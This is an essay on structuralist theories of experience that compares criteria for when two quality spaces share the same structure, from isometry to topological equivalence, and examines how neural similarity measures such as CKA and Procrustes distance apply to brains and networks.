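# Criteria for sameness of structure in structuralist theories of experience

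## Structuralism about experience and what "same structure" can mean

Phenomenal character is what it is like to have an experience, such as how red looks or how parmesan smells. Structuralism about experience is the view that relations among experiences fix phenomenal character or, in a weaker version, that those relations are all anyone can know of it. For a structuralist, the experience of red is the one close to orange, further from blue and opposite green, and a complete list of such relations fully describes its phenomenal character. The rival view is that red has a quality of its own, often called a quale, which it would keep even if every other colour vanished.

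Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, reads much of Rudolf Carnap's *Aufbau* as an early version of structuralism about experience, since Carnap tried to characterise experiences wholly through one relation, phenomenal similarity. Most of the current interest comes from neuroscience, where researchers can compare the similarities among a person's experiences with the similarities among the corresponding brain states. The same comparison is possible for an artificial network. If structuralism is true, and the brain or network has experience at all, then finding the structure of its experience tells us what that experience is like. This requires a criterion for when two structures are the same, and the five main candidates give different answers.

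### Quality spaces and three structuralist claims

Structuralists usually model a family of experiences as a quality space, in which each quality is a point and more similar qualities lie closer together. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, point out that parmesan smells more like vomit than like mint, so its smell lies nearer to that of vomit in the space. Colours need three dimensions (hue, saturation and lightness), and the hues form a ring.

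How much structure a quality space has depends on how it is constructed. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, compares two well-known methods. The philosopher Austen Clark first finds out which stimuli a subject can tell apart, and then which of two qualities the subject finds more like a third. These answers order pairs of qualities by similarity. Clark uses multidimensional scaling, a statistical procedure for finding positions whose distances reproduce the ordering, only in the last step. David Rosenthal's method uses just noticeable differences, the smallest differences between two stimuli that a subject can reliably detect. The distance between two qualities is the smallest number of such steps that leads from one to the other. Both results are called quality spaces, although Clark's data contain no distances and Rosenthal's yield a count of steps.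 Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, allow for this difference in their glossary, where such a space "need not be metric".

People who call themselves structuralists may mean any of three things. Ontic structuralism is the claim that phenomenal character is nothing but structure. In a 2022 paper of his own, Lyre holds that an experience's place in the structure fully individuates it, and that its character is relational, not intrinsic. Epistemic structuralism is the claim that we can know only the structure of experiences, though they may have some further nature. Methodological structuralism is the advice that scientists should study the structure of experience, whatever they think about the rest.

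The labels vary between papers. In *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink use "methodological" for the thesis that scientific methods give us knowledge only of structure, which Chalmers would call epistemic. Chalmers also has a fourth, conceptual version, on which the only true hypotheses we can even entertain are structural.

It is possible to accept one of these claims without the others. Chalmers, for example, is sympathetic to a mild methodological structuralism but rejects the ontic claim. He argues against it using the case of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary could learn every mathematical and structural fact about the state people are in when they see a rose and still not know what it is like to see one. If that is right, some truths about phenomenal character do not follow from truths about structure. Chalmers also finds the epistemic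 claim hard to motivate without the ontic claim. In physics, one can suppose that matter has a hidden nature that no experiment reveals. The redness of red is a poor candidate for a hidden nature, since we seem to know it and to be able to think about it perfectly well.

A structuralist can reply, as Carnap probably would have, that Mary's supposed new knowledge is an illusion. Negro (2025) argues against metaphysical structuralism in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*. The methodological claim could still hold if metaphysical structuralism is false. Kob (2023) defends the methodological claim on its own in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, and Fleming and Shea agree that similarities among experiences can guide the search for their neural basis even if those similarities are contingent.

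An ontic structuralist needs a much stricter criterion than a neuroscientist who only wants to tell one brain area from another. The ontic structuralist has to say exactly when two experiences are the same, and a criterion that is too loose will count different experiences as the same.

Some theories describe the structure of experience without being structuralist in any of these senses. Integrated information theory identifies an experience with a structure of distinctions and relations within that experience. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) holds that the experience feels the way it does in an absolute sense, "not relative to something else". For structuralists, how an experience feels depends on the other experiences one could have had. Fink and colleagues accept this consequence, which they call phenomenal holism. On this view, the whole colour space of people with red–green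 colour blindness has a different shape, so every colour they see differs from what others see. Similarly, someone who could only ever experience a single colour could not know which colour it was, or even that it was a colour.

### What "preserve" leaves open

Fink and colleagues use structure to narrow neuroscientists' search for the neural correlates of consciousness. Many brain areas correlate with an experience without being its basis, for instance because they become active just before it. To filter out such areas, Fink and colleagues propose the structural similarity constraint, which requires the neural substrate of a family of experiences to share the structure of that family. An area whose activity does not preserve this structure is at best a statistical correlate.

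Fink and colleagues illustrate the constraint with Brouwer and Heeger's 2009 brain-imaging study of colour vision. Participants saw eight hues of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in CIE L\*a\*b\*, a colour space whose distances are meant to match perceived differences. Brouwer and Heeger plotted the activity patterns for the eight hues in two dimensions. The patterns formed a ring in V4, a mid-level visual area, but not in V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, even though a decoder could identify the colours better from V1 than from V4. In the motion area MT+, the patterns were arranged randomly. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the substrate of colour experience and that V1 is probably a mere correlate.

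Fink and colleagues describe the match between V4 patterns and hues in several ways. The V4 patterns form a closed loop that does not cross itself (topology), V1 lacks the "roughly equidistant" arrangement of the hues (distance), and the V4 patterns for red are more like those for orange than like those for green (order). Squashing the loop into a thin ellipse would preserve its topology but not the even spacing.

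Their formal definitions do not choose between these. A structure, they write, is a set of items with relations on it. A mapping h from one structure to another is a homomorphism if, whenever a relation R holds among some items, the corresponding relation S holds among their images:

R(a₁, …, aₖ) ⇒ S(h(a₁), …, h(aₖ))

Fink and colleagues expect a homomorphism from neural states onto experiences, with many neural states to one experience, because brains change and damaged tissue can be replaced without any change in how colours look. What the homomorphism h must preserve depends on which relations are in R. If R includes "a and b are exactly two units apart", h must preserve distances. If R includes only "a is closer to b than c is to d", h must preserve comparisons of distance but may change every distance. They say in a note that they remain neutral on whether phenomenal structure is metrical.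 They also count two structures as similar if their corresponding relations take the same number of arguments. Any two distance functions pass this test, since each takes two arguments.

Kleiner makes the point in its most general form. If only one side comes with a structure, any mapping can be made structure-preserving by carrying the relations across and declaring them to be the structure of the other side. The claim that a mapping preserves structure therefore has content only once someone has specified what must be preserved. Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928.

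The neutrality does little harm when comparing V4 with V1, since V1 lacks both the ring and the even spacing. It does harm where the ring is preserved without the spacing, or the order without the proportions.

### Invariance classes

A criterion for sameness of structure can be specified by the set of transformations it ignores, called its invariance class. Two spaces have the same structure if some transformation in the class turns one into the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to artificial networks, comparing their representations, which are the activity patterns that networks produce for a set of stimuli. The paper requires the transformations to form a group. This means that the class includes the transformation that changes nothing, the inverse of every transformation in it, and the result of applying any two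 in succession. Without these conditions, a space might not match itself, or A might match B and B match C while A did not match C.

The idea comes from geometry. In 1872 Felix Klein proposed classifying geometries by the transformations that preserve the properties they study. School geometry studies what survives rotation, reflection, shifting and change of size. Affine geometry also allows shearing and uneven stretching, so it has parallel lines but no right angles. Topology studies what survives any continuous deformation. The psychologist S. S. Stevens applied the idea to measurement in 1946. Multiplying a list of masses by 2.2 converts kilograms to pounds without changing anything about the masses. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit also moves the zero point. On the ten-step hardness scale for minerals, any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed, so a number twice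 as high doesn't mean that a mineral is twice as hard.

Writers on consciousness already use such classes. According to *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), a statement that uses a subject's private colour labels has meaning for other people only up to isometries of colour space. Two sequences of labels express the same fact if an isometry carries one onto the other.

### Five criteria

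Take two spaces X and Y with distances d_X and d_Y, and a pairing f that matches each point of X with exactly one point of Y and leaves none over. The strictest criterion is isometry:

d_Y(f(a), f(b)) = d_X(a, b) for all a and b

In ordinary flat space this keeps every length and every angle. It discards only position and orientation, so one may shift, rotate or reflect.

Similarity up to scale relaxes this by a single number. For some positive c, the same for all pairs,

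d_Y(f(a), f(b)) = c · d_X(a, b)

Matching up to scale preserves angles and ratios of distances, but not the unit of distance. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig 2023) gives a reason to allow this rescaling. If a distance function passes the usual tests for describing experience, so does every positive multiple of it. Anyone who requires exact isometry therefore has to explain what fixes the unit.

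Invertible linear maps need more than a table of distances, because they apply to points with coordinates. Y has the same structure as X if

f(x) = Ax

for some square matrix A that has an inverse. Unless the origin of the space means something, one should allow a shift too, f(x) = Ax + b, which makes the map affine. Straight lines stay straight, parallels stay parallel, and the midpoint between two qualities is still the midpoint. Angles go, and so does any comparison of lengths that lie in different directions.

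Rank order of distances goes back to the table and throws away the amounts:

d_X(a, b) < d_X(c, e) if and only if d_Y(f(a), f(b)) < d_Y(f(c), f(e))

In other words, one may apply any strictly increasing function to all the distances, provided that some space has the resulting distances. The only structure that remains is which pairs are closer together than which others.

Finally, topological equivalence requires only that f and its inverse be continuous. It preserves holes and the number of separate pieces, so a ring stays a ring of some kind. Lengths, angles, straightness and the order of distances can all change.

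### Four qualities, four changes

Suppose a small quality space has four qualities, at P(0, 0), Q(1, 0), R(0, 2) and S(3, 3). We can change it in four ways, each starting from the original: rotate the space by a quarter turn, triple every distance, stretch the first axis by a factor of three, or move only S to (3, 3.2).

| Space | PQ | PR | QR | RS | QS | PS | Same structure as the original under |
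|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.61 | 4.24 | – |
| Rotated | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.61 | 4.24 | isometry, scale, linear, rank order |
| Tripled | 3 | 6 | 6.71 | 9.49 | 10.82 | 12.73 | scale, linear, rank order |
| First axis × 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.61 | 9.06 | 6.71 | 9.49 | linear |
| S moved | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.39 | rank order |

The stretch is a linear map by construction, but it changes the order of the distances. P was closer to Q than to R, and now it is closer to R. The order of RS and QS also flips. If these points were colours, a subject with the original space and a subject with the stretched one would disagree about which of two colours is more like a third.

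Moving S does the opposite. It preserves the ranking of all six distances, but no linear map can produce it. P, Q and R have not moved, and a linear map of the plane that fixes (1, 0) and (0, 2) fixes every point. Adding a shift does not help, because P is fixed too. The coefficients of S in terms of Q and R also show the difference. Originally, S is 3Q + 1.5R. Any linear map preserves these coefficients, so after the stretch (9, 3) is still 3(3, 0) + 1.5(0, 2). After the move, S is 3Q + 1.6R.

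The five criteria are only partly ordered from strict to loose. Every isometry is a similarity transformation (with c = 1), and in flat space every similarity transformation is both affine and order-keeping. But neither the affine criterion nor the rank-order criterion is stricter than the other, since the stretch is affine but changes the rank order, while the move preserves the rank order but isn't affine. A structuralist who finds exact distances too demanding therefore has to choose between two ways of loosening the criterion.

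Any mapping of a full, continuous plane to itself that preserves the order of all distances must be a similarity transformation. S can be moved slightly without changing that order only because there are just a few points. But the number of points does not restrict the choice of linear map.

Not all the other criteria imply topological equivalence. Spaces related by an invertible linear map are topologically equivalent, because such maps are continuous in both directions. Spaces with the same rank order of distances are also topologically equivalent if neither has isolated points, but otherwise they may not be. For example, suppose we add one unit to the distance between every two distinct points on a continuous line. The result still obeys the rules for a distance, and the order of the distances is unchanged. But every point is now isolated, at least one unit away from all others, so the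 new space is not topologically equivalent to the original line.

### Why topology needs more than a list of points

The table has no entry for topological equivalence because all four-point spaces with positive distances between their points are topologically the same. In any space with finitely many such points, each point has a circle around it small enough to contain no other. Every point is therefore isolated, which makes every one-to-one pairing between two four-point spaces continuous in both directions. All 24 possible pairings are equally good.

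Stipulating some other topology would constrain little, as Kleiner and Ludwig show. Any set can carry the discrete topology, in which every subset is open. It can also carry a coarser topology, in which the only open sets are the empty set, some chosen part A, the remainder and the whole set. Both satisfy the axioms, and neither choice draws on any fact about experience.

Topology does distinguish between some continuous spaces. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) contrasts the physical spectrum with the space of hues to show that a quality space need not mirror a physical one. The spectrum is a line from short wavelengths to long ones, while the hues form a ring, because purple looks similar to both blue and red and so joins the two ends. If the ring is bent into a kidney shape so that red and green almost touch, the distances between hues change,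 and so does the ranking of those distances, but the kidney is topologically the same as the ring. If the ring is instead cut between two neighbouring hues and laid out as an open arc, the topology changes, and no pairing of the arc's points with the ring's is continuous in both directions. This is because removing a single point leaves a ring in one piece but splits an arc in two, unless the point is an endpoint.

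Experiments sample such spaces at only a few points. Suppose one set of eight hues comes from a complete ring and another comes from the same ring with a narrow gap between two of the sampled hues. The pairwise distances are identical in both sets, so no analysis of the eight points could find the gap. Similarly, the closed loop that Fink and colleagues see in V4 runs through eight clusters of measurements, and whoever interprets the data adds the connections between neighbouring clusters.

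Adding neighbourhood structure requires a rule for which qualities count as neighbours, and the verdict can depend on the rule. If we link any two of the original qualities P, Q, R and S that are less than 2.1 apart, we get a chain from Q through P to R, with S on its own. Raising the threshold to 2.3 also links Q and R, which makes a triangle. At 3.2, S is linked to R, so all four qualities are connected. With a fixed threshold, the links also depend on the unit of distance, so the tripled space has none at 2.1. Linking each quality to its nearest neighbour avoids this dependence on the unit, but it uses the order of distances. Both rules therefore derive neighbourhoods from distances, which the criterion was supposed to do without.

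### A criterion and a score

All five criteria give a yes or a no. Researchers who compare brains or networks nearly always report a number instead. In representational similarity analysis, for example, they write down the dissimilarity matrix of each system, which is the table of distances between all pairs in a stimulus set, and correlate the two tables, often by rank. The stimuli settle which point goes with which. (A structuralist who wants relations alone to do this has a harder task, since a space with an automorphism, a mapping onto itself that keeps all its structure, allows more than one pairing.)

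A score also has an invariance class, the set of changes that leave it unaltered, but the class does not determine the score. For example, Spearman's rank correlation between the six distances in the original space and those in the stretched one is 0.89, while Kendall's is 0.73. Both coefficients depend only on order and reach 1 exactly when the order is the same, but two swaps in the order lower them by different amounts. Measures for neural networks can also share an invariance class and still differ. According to Klabunde and colleagues, centred kernel alignment and singular vector canonical correlation analysis are both invariant to rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling, and to nothing broader on their list. The first compares tables of similarities between stimuli, while the second removes noise and then finds correlated directions in the two spaces, so their scores can differ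 when the match is imperfect.

Two spaces can also score high under one class and fail to match under another. The raw distances in the original space correlate at 0.9996 with those in the space where S was moved, and at 0.86 with those in the stretched space. Yet only the stretched space matches the original by the linear criterion. This is why *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rise in one similarity score does not show convergence in every aspect of geometry. For the same reason, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), which tests several measures on both networks and brains, recommends interpreting each measure according to the kind of structure it can recover.

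Scores are good enough for the methodological structuralist. Kob holds that structural similarity is "not an all-or-nothing affair" and that an exact mapping between a quality space and a neural space is often out of reach. Fink and colleagues admit that V4 does not capture the colour space perfectly and only does better than the other areas. But if structure is all there is to phenomenal character, as the ontic structuralist holds, a match of 0.89 has to imply something about what the experience is like. It might imply that the two experiences are nearly alike, but then someone has to show that Spearman's 0.89 measures the likeness and Kendall's 0.73 does not. Or there might be a cut-off above which the experiences count as the same, but no invariance class supplies one.

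## The case for distances: exact isometry and similarity up to scale

Suppose two people agree that orange lies between red and yellow, and that it is closer to red. One of them would place the three hues at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, so that orange is almost halfway. The other would place them at 0, 1 and 10, so that orange is barely different from red. The rank order of the three distances is the same for both people, yet it is hard to believe that orange looks the same to them. For one it is a colour in its own right, and for the other it is a slight variant of red. (With more colours, order alone would leave less room for such differences.)

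The general argument for distances starts from colours seen together. On the quality space hypothesis, which Fleming and Shea set out, the phenomenal character of an experience includes relations of similarity. The modest version covers only qualities present at the same time. Someone who sees a tomato next to an orange experiences the contrast between the two colours as well as the colours themselves. The stronger version, phenomenal holism, covers every quality the subject could have had. On both versions, contrast comes in degrees. A tomato contrasts more with a lemon than with an orange, and the difference may be slight or large. If the amount of contrast is part of what the scene is like, then two subjects with the same experience must experience the same amounts of contrast, and their quality spaces must have the same distances.

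The weakest premise is that perceived similarity comes in amounts. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, grants that orange is more like red than like green, but asks whether red is more like turquoise or more like forest green. Most people will have no ready answer. If there is no fact about which color is more similar in such cases, there is no fact about the amounts of similarity either. So anyone who requires distances to match has to explain where they come from.

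### Two sources of distances

Austen Clark argues in *Sensory Qualities* (1993) that the distances come from comparative judgements, by way of multidimensional scaling. (How much distance one can recover from order alone is a question for the rank-order criterion.) Rosenthal objects that these judgements rest on introspection, which is unreliable. People are slower and less accurate when asked to match colours by how the colours look than when asked to match them by the properties of the object. For animals, Clark borrows a test from W. V. Quine, which counts stimulus a as more like b than like c if the animal's learned response to a carries over to b but not to c. Rosenthal replies that different responses would almost certainly give different results.

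Rosenthal counts just noticeable differences instead, starting from any coloured stimulus and working outwards in every direction until further changes produce nothing the subject can perceive. The result maps all the stimuli the subject can tell apart. It also maps the subject's mental qualities, because nobody could discriminate two stimuli that produced the same quality. Rosenthal intends the construction as an account of what the distances are. He doesn't expect anyone to test every step, and he accepts multidimensional scaling as a practical shortcut.

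Clark's method fixes a quality through judgements that relate it to all the others. Rosenthal's method fixes it as the one that lets us tell a certain stimulus from its nearest neighbours, and adds up these local relations to get longer distances. Isometry between two spaces built in Rosenthal's way therefore requires only a one-to-one pairing that matches neighbours with neighbours, because every path then keeps its number of steps and so every distance matches too.

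### Precision: regions instead of points

Andrew Lee, in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, keeps distances but rejects points. An object that looks crimson straight ahead of you may look red, but no particular shade of red, at the edge of your visual field. Lee calls this a difference in precision. No single point on the hue axis can represent the peripheral experience. Adding an axis for precision would not help, because the model would still have to give peripheral red an exact hue, and it could not represent an experience that is precise in hue but imprecise in brightness.

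Lee therefore models each quality as a region, and a smaller region stands for a more precise quality. He needs two measures to compare regions A and B:

qual(A, B) = [avg(A, B\A) · μ(B\A) + avg(B, A\B) · μ(A\B)] / μ(A ∪ B)

prec(A, B) = size of the smaller region / size of the larger region

Here μ is the size of a region, B\A is the part of B outside A, and avg is the average distance between the points of two regions. Suppose an imprecise red covers the hue axis from 0 to 4 and a precise red covers it from 1 to 3. Both are centred at 2, so a model that put each quality at its central point would count them as identical. Lee's measures give a qualitative distance of 0.75 and a precision ratio of 0.5.

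For two spaces to match, a mapping must now carry possible qualities onto possible qualities, region by region, as well as preserve the distances between points. Two people could share a hue ring exactly and still differ in structure if only one of them has imprecise colours at the edge of vision. The mapping must also preserve qual and prec separately, because Lee doubts that there is a fact about how to combine them into one overall similarity.

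Lee also considers the hypothesis that all regions are balls, meaning that each quality is equally imprecise in all directions. Rotating or enlarging a space leaves balls as balls, but stretching it along one axis turns them into ellipsoids. If true, the hypothesis would be another reason to prefer the distance criteria to linear maps. But it is probably too strict, since it excludes colours that are precise in hue and vague in brightness.

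If we double the hue axis and everything on it, the qualitative distance between the two reds rises from 0.75 to 1.5, but the precision ratio stays at 0.5. A similarity transformation therefore preserves the ratio but multiplies every qualitative distance by the same number, while an isometry preserves both measures. Both criteria still apply to regions, and the choice between them still depends on whether experience has an absolute unit.

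### Just noticeable differences as a unit

The idea that experiences differ by measurable distances is as old as the measurement of sensation. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber ordered sensations by the stimuli that produced them. Gustav Fechner wanted to quantify them, and *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* explains that he needed a unit to do so. He assumed that each just noticeable difference adds an equal increment of sensation. Since the just noticeable change in a sound is roughly a constant fraction of its intensity, adding up these increments makes loudness a logarithmic function of intensity.

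A first difficulty is that the size of a step depends on the experimenter. A subject counts as noticing a difference if they report it on a set percentage of trials, and Rosenthal mentions that researchers sometimes use 50 per cent and sometimes more. In a two-choice task with constant, normally distributed noise, raising the standard from 76 to 92 per cent correct doubles the size of every step, so a person with 100 steps between red and green by the first standard has 50 by the second. Experimenters can address this by applying the same standard to everybody. If one person still has twice as many steps as another, the difference comes from the people rather than the experimenter, though it may not be a difference in their experience.

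Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) give one reason for doubt in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*. Eight participants repeatedly picked the odd one out of three coloured objects, in about 6,000 trials each, with another 6,000 to validate the results. From these data Hong and colleagues could predict how well each participant would tell apart any two colours of equal luminance. But they stress that a threshold depends on the size of the change in the internal signal relative to the internal noise. The same thresholds could arise because noise varies from colour to colour or because the signal changes faster in some parts of colour space than in others. So a person may have few discriminable steps between red and green because the two colours lie close together in their representation, or because noise blurs colours that lie far apart. We have reason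 to think that red and green look more alike to them only in the first case.

Another reason comes from Rosenthal himself, who cites experiments by Diana Raffman in which people judged two slightly different colours to be identical, although their performance in matching tasks reflected the difference. He concludes that discrimination is finer than appearance, and that conscious qualities have aspects that remain unconscious. This fits his theory, which defines mental qualities by what they let us discriminate, but it makes discriminable steps harder to use as a unit of phenomenal character, because some of them make no difference to what the experience is like. Rosenthal replies that a colour appears the way it does when one perceives an object of a certain kind, so the steps still determine how appearances are ordered, though each appearance covers a range of steps. But he does not say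 how many steps make up one difference in appearance, and this number may vary across the space.

The steps may also be unequal, which is why Clark objected to counting them. Rosenthal answers that they vary little compared with any other measure, and that there is no measure of similarity except the count. In hearing, at least, people's judgements of loudness provide another measure, and its results differ from the count. According to *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception*, adding up the just noticeable differences of two different sounds did not predict how their loudness grows. S. S. Stevens replaced Fechner's logarithm with a power law based on direct estimates of magnitude. In colour vision, *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that the boundaries between colour categories matter more for large differences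 than for small ones. If so, a large difference is not just a sum of small ones.

These last two results count against both distance criteria if the distances are derived from steps, since unequal steps distort proportions as well as totals. Similarity up to scale needs only the proportions, which can come from another source such as Clark's comparisons, but exact isometry would still need a unit.

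### A hundred steps or fifty

Two subjects might experience the colours in the same order and proportions, but with 100 noticeable steps between red and green for the first and 50 for the second. Orange is then 20 steps from red and yellow is 50 for the first subject, compared with 10 and 25 for the second. Their experiences differ if sameness requires exact isometry, but are the same if it requires only similarity up to scale, because halving the first subject's distances gives the second's.

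Differences in scale arise in real experiments. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) asked eight observers to adjust a colour until it looked notably different in quality from a reference colour, a difference about ten times larger than the smallest detectable one. The observers did this for 35 reference colours, in 14 directions from each. Their results agreed very well once each observer's distances had been multiplied by a single number specific to that observer. That number could describe the observer's experience, but it could also describe how strictly the observer interpreted "notably". Koenderink and colleagues attribute it to the observer's criterion and remove it.

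The best reply for isometry is that the first subject has shades that the second lacks. The first has 99 intermediate colours between red and green, and the second has 49. The smallest noticeable difference is also the same kind of experience for both, and the first has twice as many of these differences between red and green. Pain is a more vivid example. If someone's pains were all half as intense as yours but stood in the same proportions, similarity up to scale would count their pains as the same as yours. That seems wrong, and the difference in intensity would matter a great deal to both of you.

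A defender of similarity up to scale can answer that both subjects make the same comparisons. Asked how different red and green are, they can answer only by mentioning other differences, and both will say that it is twice the difference between red and yellow. Fleming and Shea take this view when they write that what defines a psychological space is "not absolute quantities, but distances between different stimuli". As for pain, a person whose pains alone were halved would compare them differently with loud noises or bright lights, so the structure of their whole experience would change. This answer assumes that comparisons between the senses are part of experience. Fleming and Shea doubt that the similarity between the colour of one thing and the size of another is part of experience at all. If pain can't be compared with anything else either, halving a person's pains would leave the structure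 of their experience unchanged, and the objection would stand.

For colour, Lee's regions offer a better way out. He conjectures that precision goes with discriminatory grain, which is the number of regions that fit into a space without overlapping. In his example, Aya can make 36 discriminations among 50 colour chips and Beto only 9, because Beto's colours take up larger regions. The number of steps between red and green is then roughly the distance between them divided by the width of a region. Doubling the whole space doubles both, so the number stays the same. It follows that no similarity transformation can turn a space with 100 steps into one with 50, once the regions belong to the structure. Both criteria now count the two subjects as different. The difference is in how precise their colours are, and not in how far apart red and green are. (If the second subject's discriminations are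 coarser only because of noise, the colours themselves may be just as precise, and then the experience may be the same after all.)

The same holds if we keep Rosenthal's steps and drop the regions. The first subject has 101 colours from red to green, counting both ends, and the second has 51, so their colours cannot be paired one to one. The verdict that the two have the same experience came from comparing only a few named colours and not the shades between them.

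Exact isometry therefore differs from similarity up to scale only when everything, including the distances, regions and steps, grows by the same factor. No discrimination, comparison or judgement within the family of qualities would then change. An ontic structuralist could still insist that experience had changed, but would have to posit an amount of difference not fixed by its relation to any other difference. Such an amount looks much like the intrinsic quality that structuralists set out to avoid. Similarity up to scale, with precision included, is therefore the better of the two distance criteria, though pain remains a problem for it if pains cannot be compared with anything else.

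### Measuring the match

To test either criterion on brains or networks, researchers record the responses of two systems to the same m stimuli. They arrange the responses in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron or unit, and subtract the mean from each column. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of distances between such tables, two of which correspond exactly to the two criteria.

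The first uses Procrustes alignment, which rotates and reflects one set of points until it fits the other as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is zero only if the two sets of points are isometric. The second measure divides out the size of each set and gives the angle that remains after the best rotation:

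θ(X, Y) = min over Q of arccos( ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

Here ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The angle is zero only if the sets are the same up to scale. If one system has fewer units, we can add columns of zeros to its matrix.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing networks. It needs no search for the best rotation, and its linear version is

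CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 under exactly the same condition that makes the angle zero. For the four qualities P, Q, R and S from the earlier example, the three measures give these values:

| Compared with the original | Procrustes distance | Angle | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0 | 0° | 1 |
| Tripled | 7.14 | 0° | 1 |
| First axis × 3 | 4.63 | 20.8° | 0.87 |
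| S moved | 0.13 | 1.4° | 0.9996 |

By Procrustes distance, the tripled space is further from the original than the stretched one, although tripling preserves every proportion and stretching does not. Anyone who uses this distance to compare experiences is therefore committed to an absolute unit, whether or not they meant to be.

Williams and colleagues recommend their measures because they obey the triangle inequality, which means that if two systems are both close to a third, they cannot be very far from each other. CKA in its usual form does not guarantee this. The inequality matters to a structuralist who wants to treat scores as degrees of similarity between experiences. Without it, A's experience could count as nearly the same as B's, and B's as nearly the same as C's, while A's counted as very different from C's.

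### Do the reasons from network training carry over?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure for networks should ignore rotation. Networks have no privileged order of units, so a measure must at least ignore reshuffling, which is a special case of rotation and reflection. In addition, if the initial weights have no preferred direction, training on rotated activations leads to the same range of outcomes with the same probabilities. Stretching the activations unevenly would change the outcomes. This is one of their reasons for not going further and ignoring all invertible linear maps. (The other is a theorem about networks with more units than stimuli.)

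The argument from training shows which representations a network is equally likely to end up with, but not that those representations would feel the same. A child might be equally likely to grow up with either of two colour experiences, but that would not make the experiences the same. A structuralist has a simpler reason to ignore rotation. The distances between qualities do not depend on which neuron belongs to which axis, so if experience consists of those distances, rotation leaves it unchanged.

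However, Klabunde and colleagues note that ignoring rotation makes no sense where the axes have a meaning, as in word representations with an axis from "dark" to "bright". Colours may also have meaningful axes. If we experience one colour as lighter than another, and not only as a certain distance from it, then a structure made only of distances leaves out that relation.

Kornblith and colleagues offer hardly any argument for ignoring overall scale, writing that they "expect" a measure to do so. Their appeal to training would, if anything, count against it, because they point out that the solution a network reaches can depend on the scale of its input. For experience, the reason for ignoring scale has to be the lack of an absolute unit.

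One of their observations does bear on perceived similarity. Distances between images inside a trained network are consistent across networks, and programs that generate or restyle images produce better-looking results when they minimise these distances instead of differences between pixels. This suggests that the distances carry information about how alike images look to people, but we can infer little from it about what distances would mean for the network.

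### What the scores fail to detect

CKA can be high even when two systems have nothing in common along an entire dimension. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) shows that CKA weights each direction in a space by how much the responses vary along it, so directions with high variance dominate. Suppose two systems have the same hues, and hue accounts for ten times as much variance as lightness. If we replace the lightness values in one system with an unrelated pattern of the same variance, CKA is still 100/101, or 0.99. The angle after Procrustes alignment is 24.6 degrees, which is larger than for the stretched space in the table. If these were experiences, two subjects could score 0.99 while disagreeing completely about which colours are light and which are dark.

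Scores can also be high when the systems have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual estimator of CKA is inflated in small samples, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about samples that are small relative to the number of units. For example, two systems of 900 units each will score about 0.9 if they respond to 100 stimuli with independent random noise. In so many dimensions, random points lie at nearly the same distance from each other, so the two tables of distances look alike. Shuffling the stimuli in one system would hardly change the score. A corrected estimator brings it to about zero.

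Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how networks work inside with little effect on their similarity scores. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5 per cent of digits correctly and had a CKA of 0.976 with ordinary networks. Their Procrustes scores did not differ significantly. But a measure of how the units were organised was 0.50 for the specialised networks, compared with 0.96 for the others, and the specialised networks classified 28 per cent of heavily blurred digits correctly, compared with 32 per cent.

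A structuralist can accept part of this. The organisation of the units is not a relation among qualities, so a criterion for the structure of experience may well ignore it. The blurred digits are more troubling because the two kinds of network matched on the stimuli in the comparison but differed on others, so a match on a sample does not establish a match across the whole space. Bertram and colleagues also found that, in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons was enough to bring most scores close to their maximum. Because a small part of a brain area can match as well as the whole, it is hard to use a structural match to identify the neurons underlying an experience, as Fink and colleagues hope to do with brain areas.

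CKA can also drop even when nothing that matters seems to have changed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can carry equivalent representations and still get a low CKA, for instance if one contains duplicate units. Suppose that in the four-quality example one neuron encodes the first axis and another the second. Replacing the first neuron with nine copies of itself multiplies its contribution to every squared distance by nine, which is the same as stretching the first axis by a factor of three, so CKA falls to 0.87. The neurons that receive these signals could divide the copies' input by nine, and the system would behave exactly as before. Yet if distances between activity patterns determine what experience is like, the extra copies have changed how every colour looks. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a measure of neural distance that does not depend on how many neurons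 carry the same signal.

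## The case for invertible linear maps: what the rest of the system can read out

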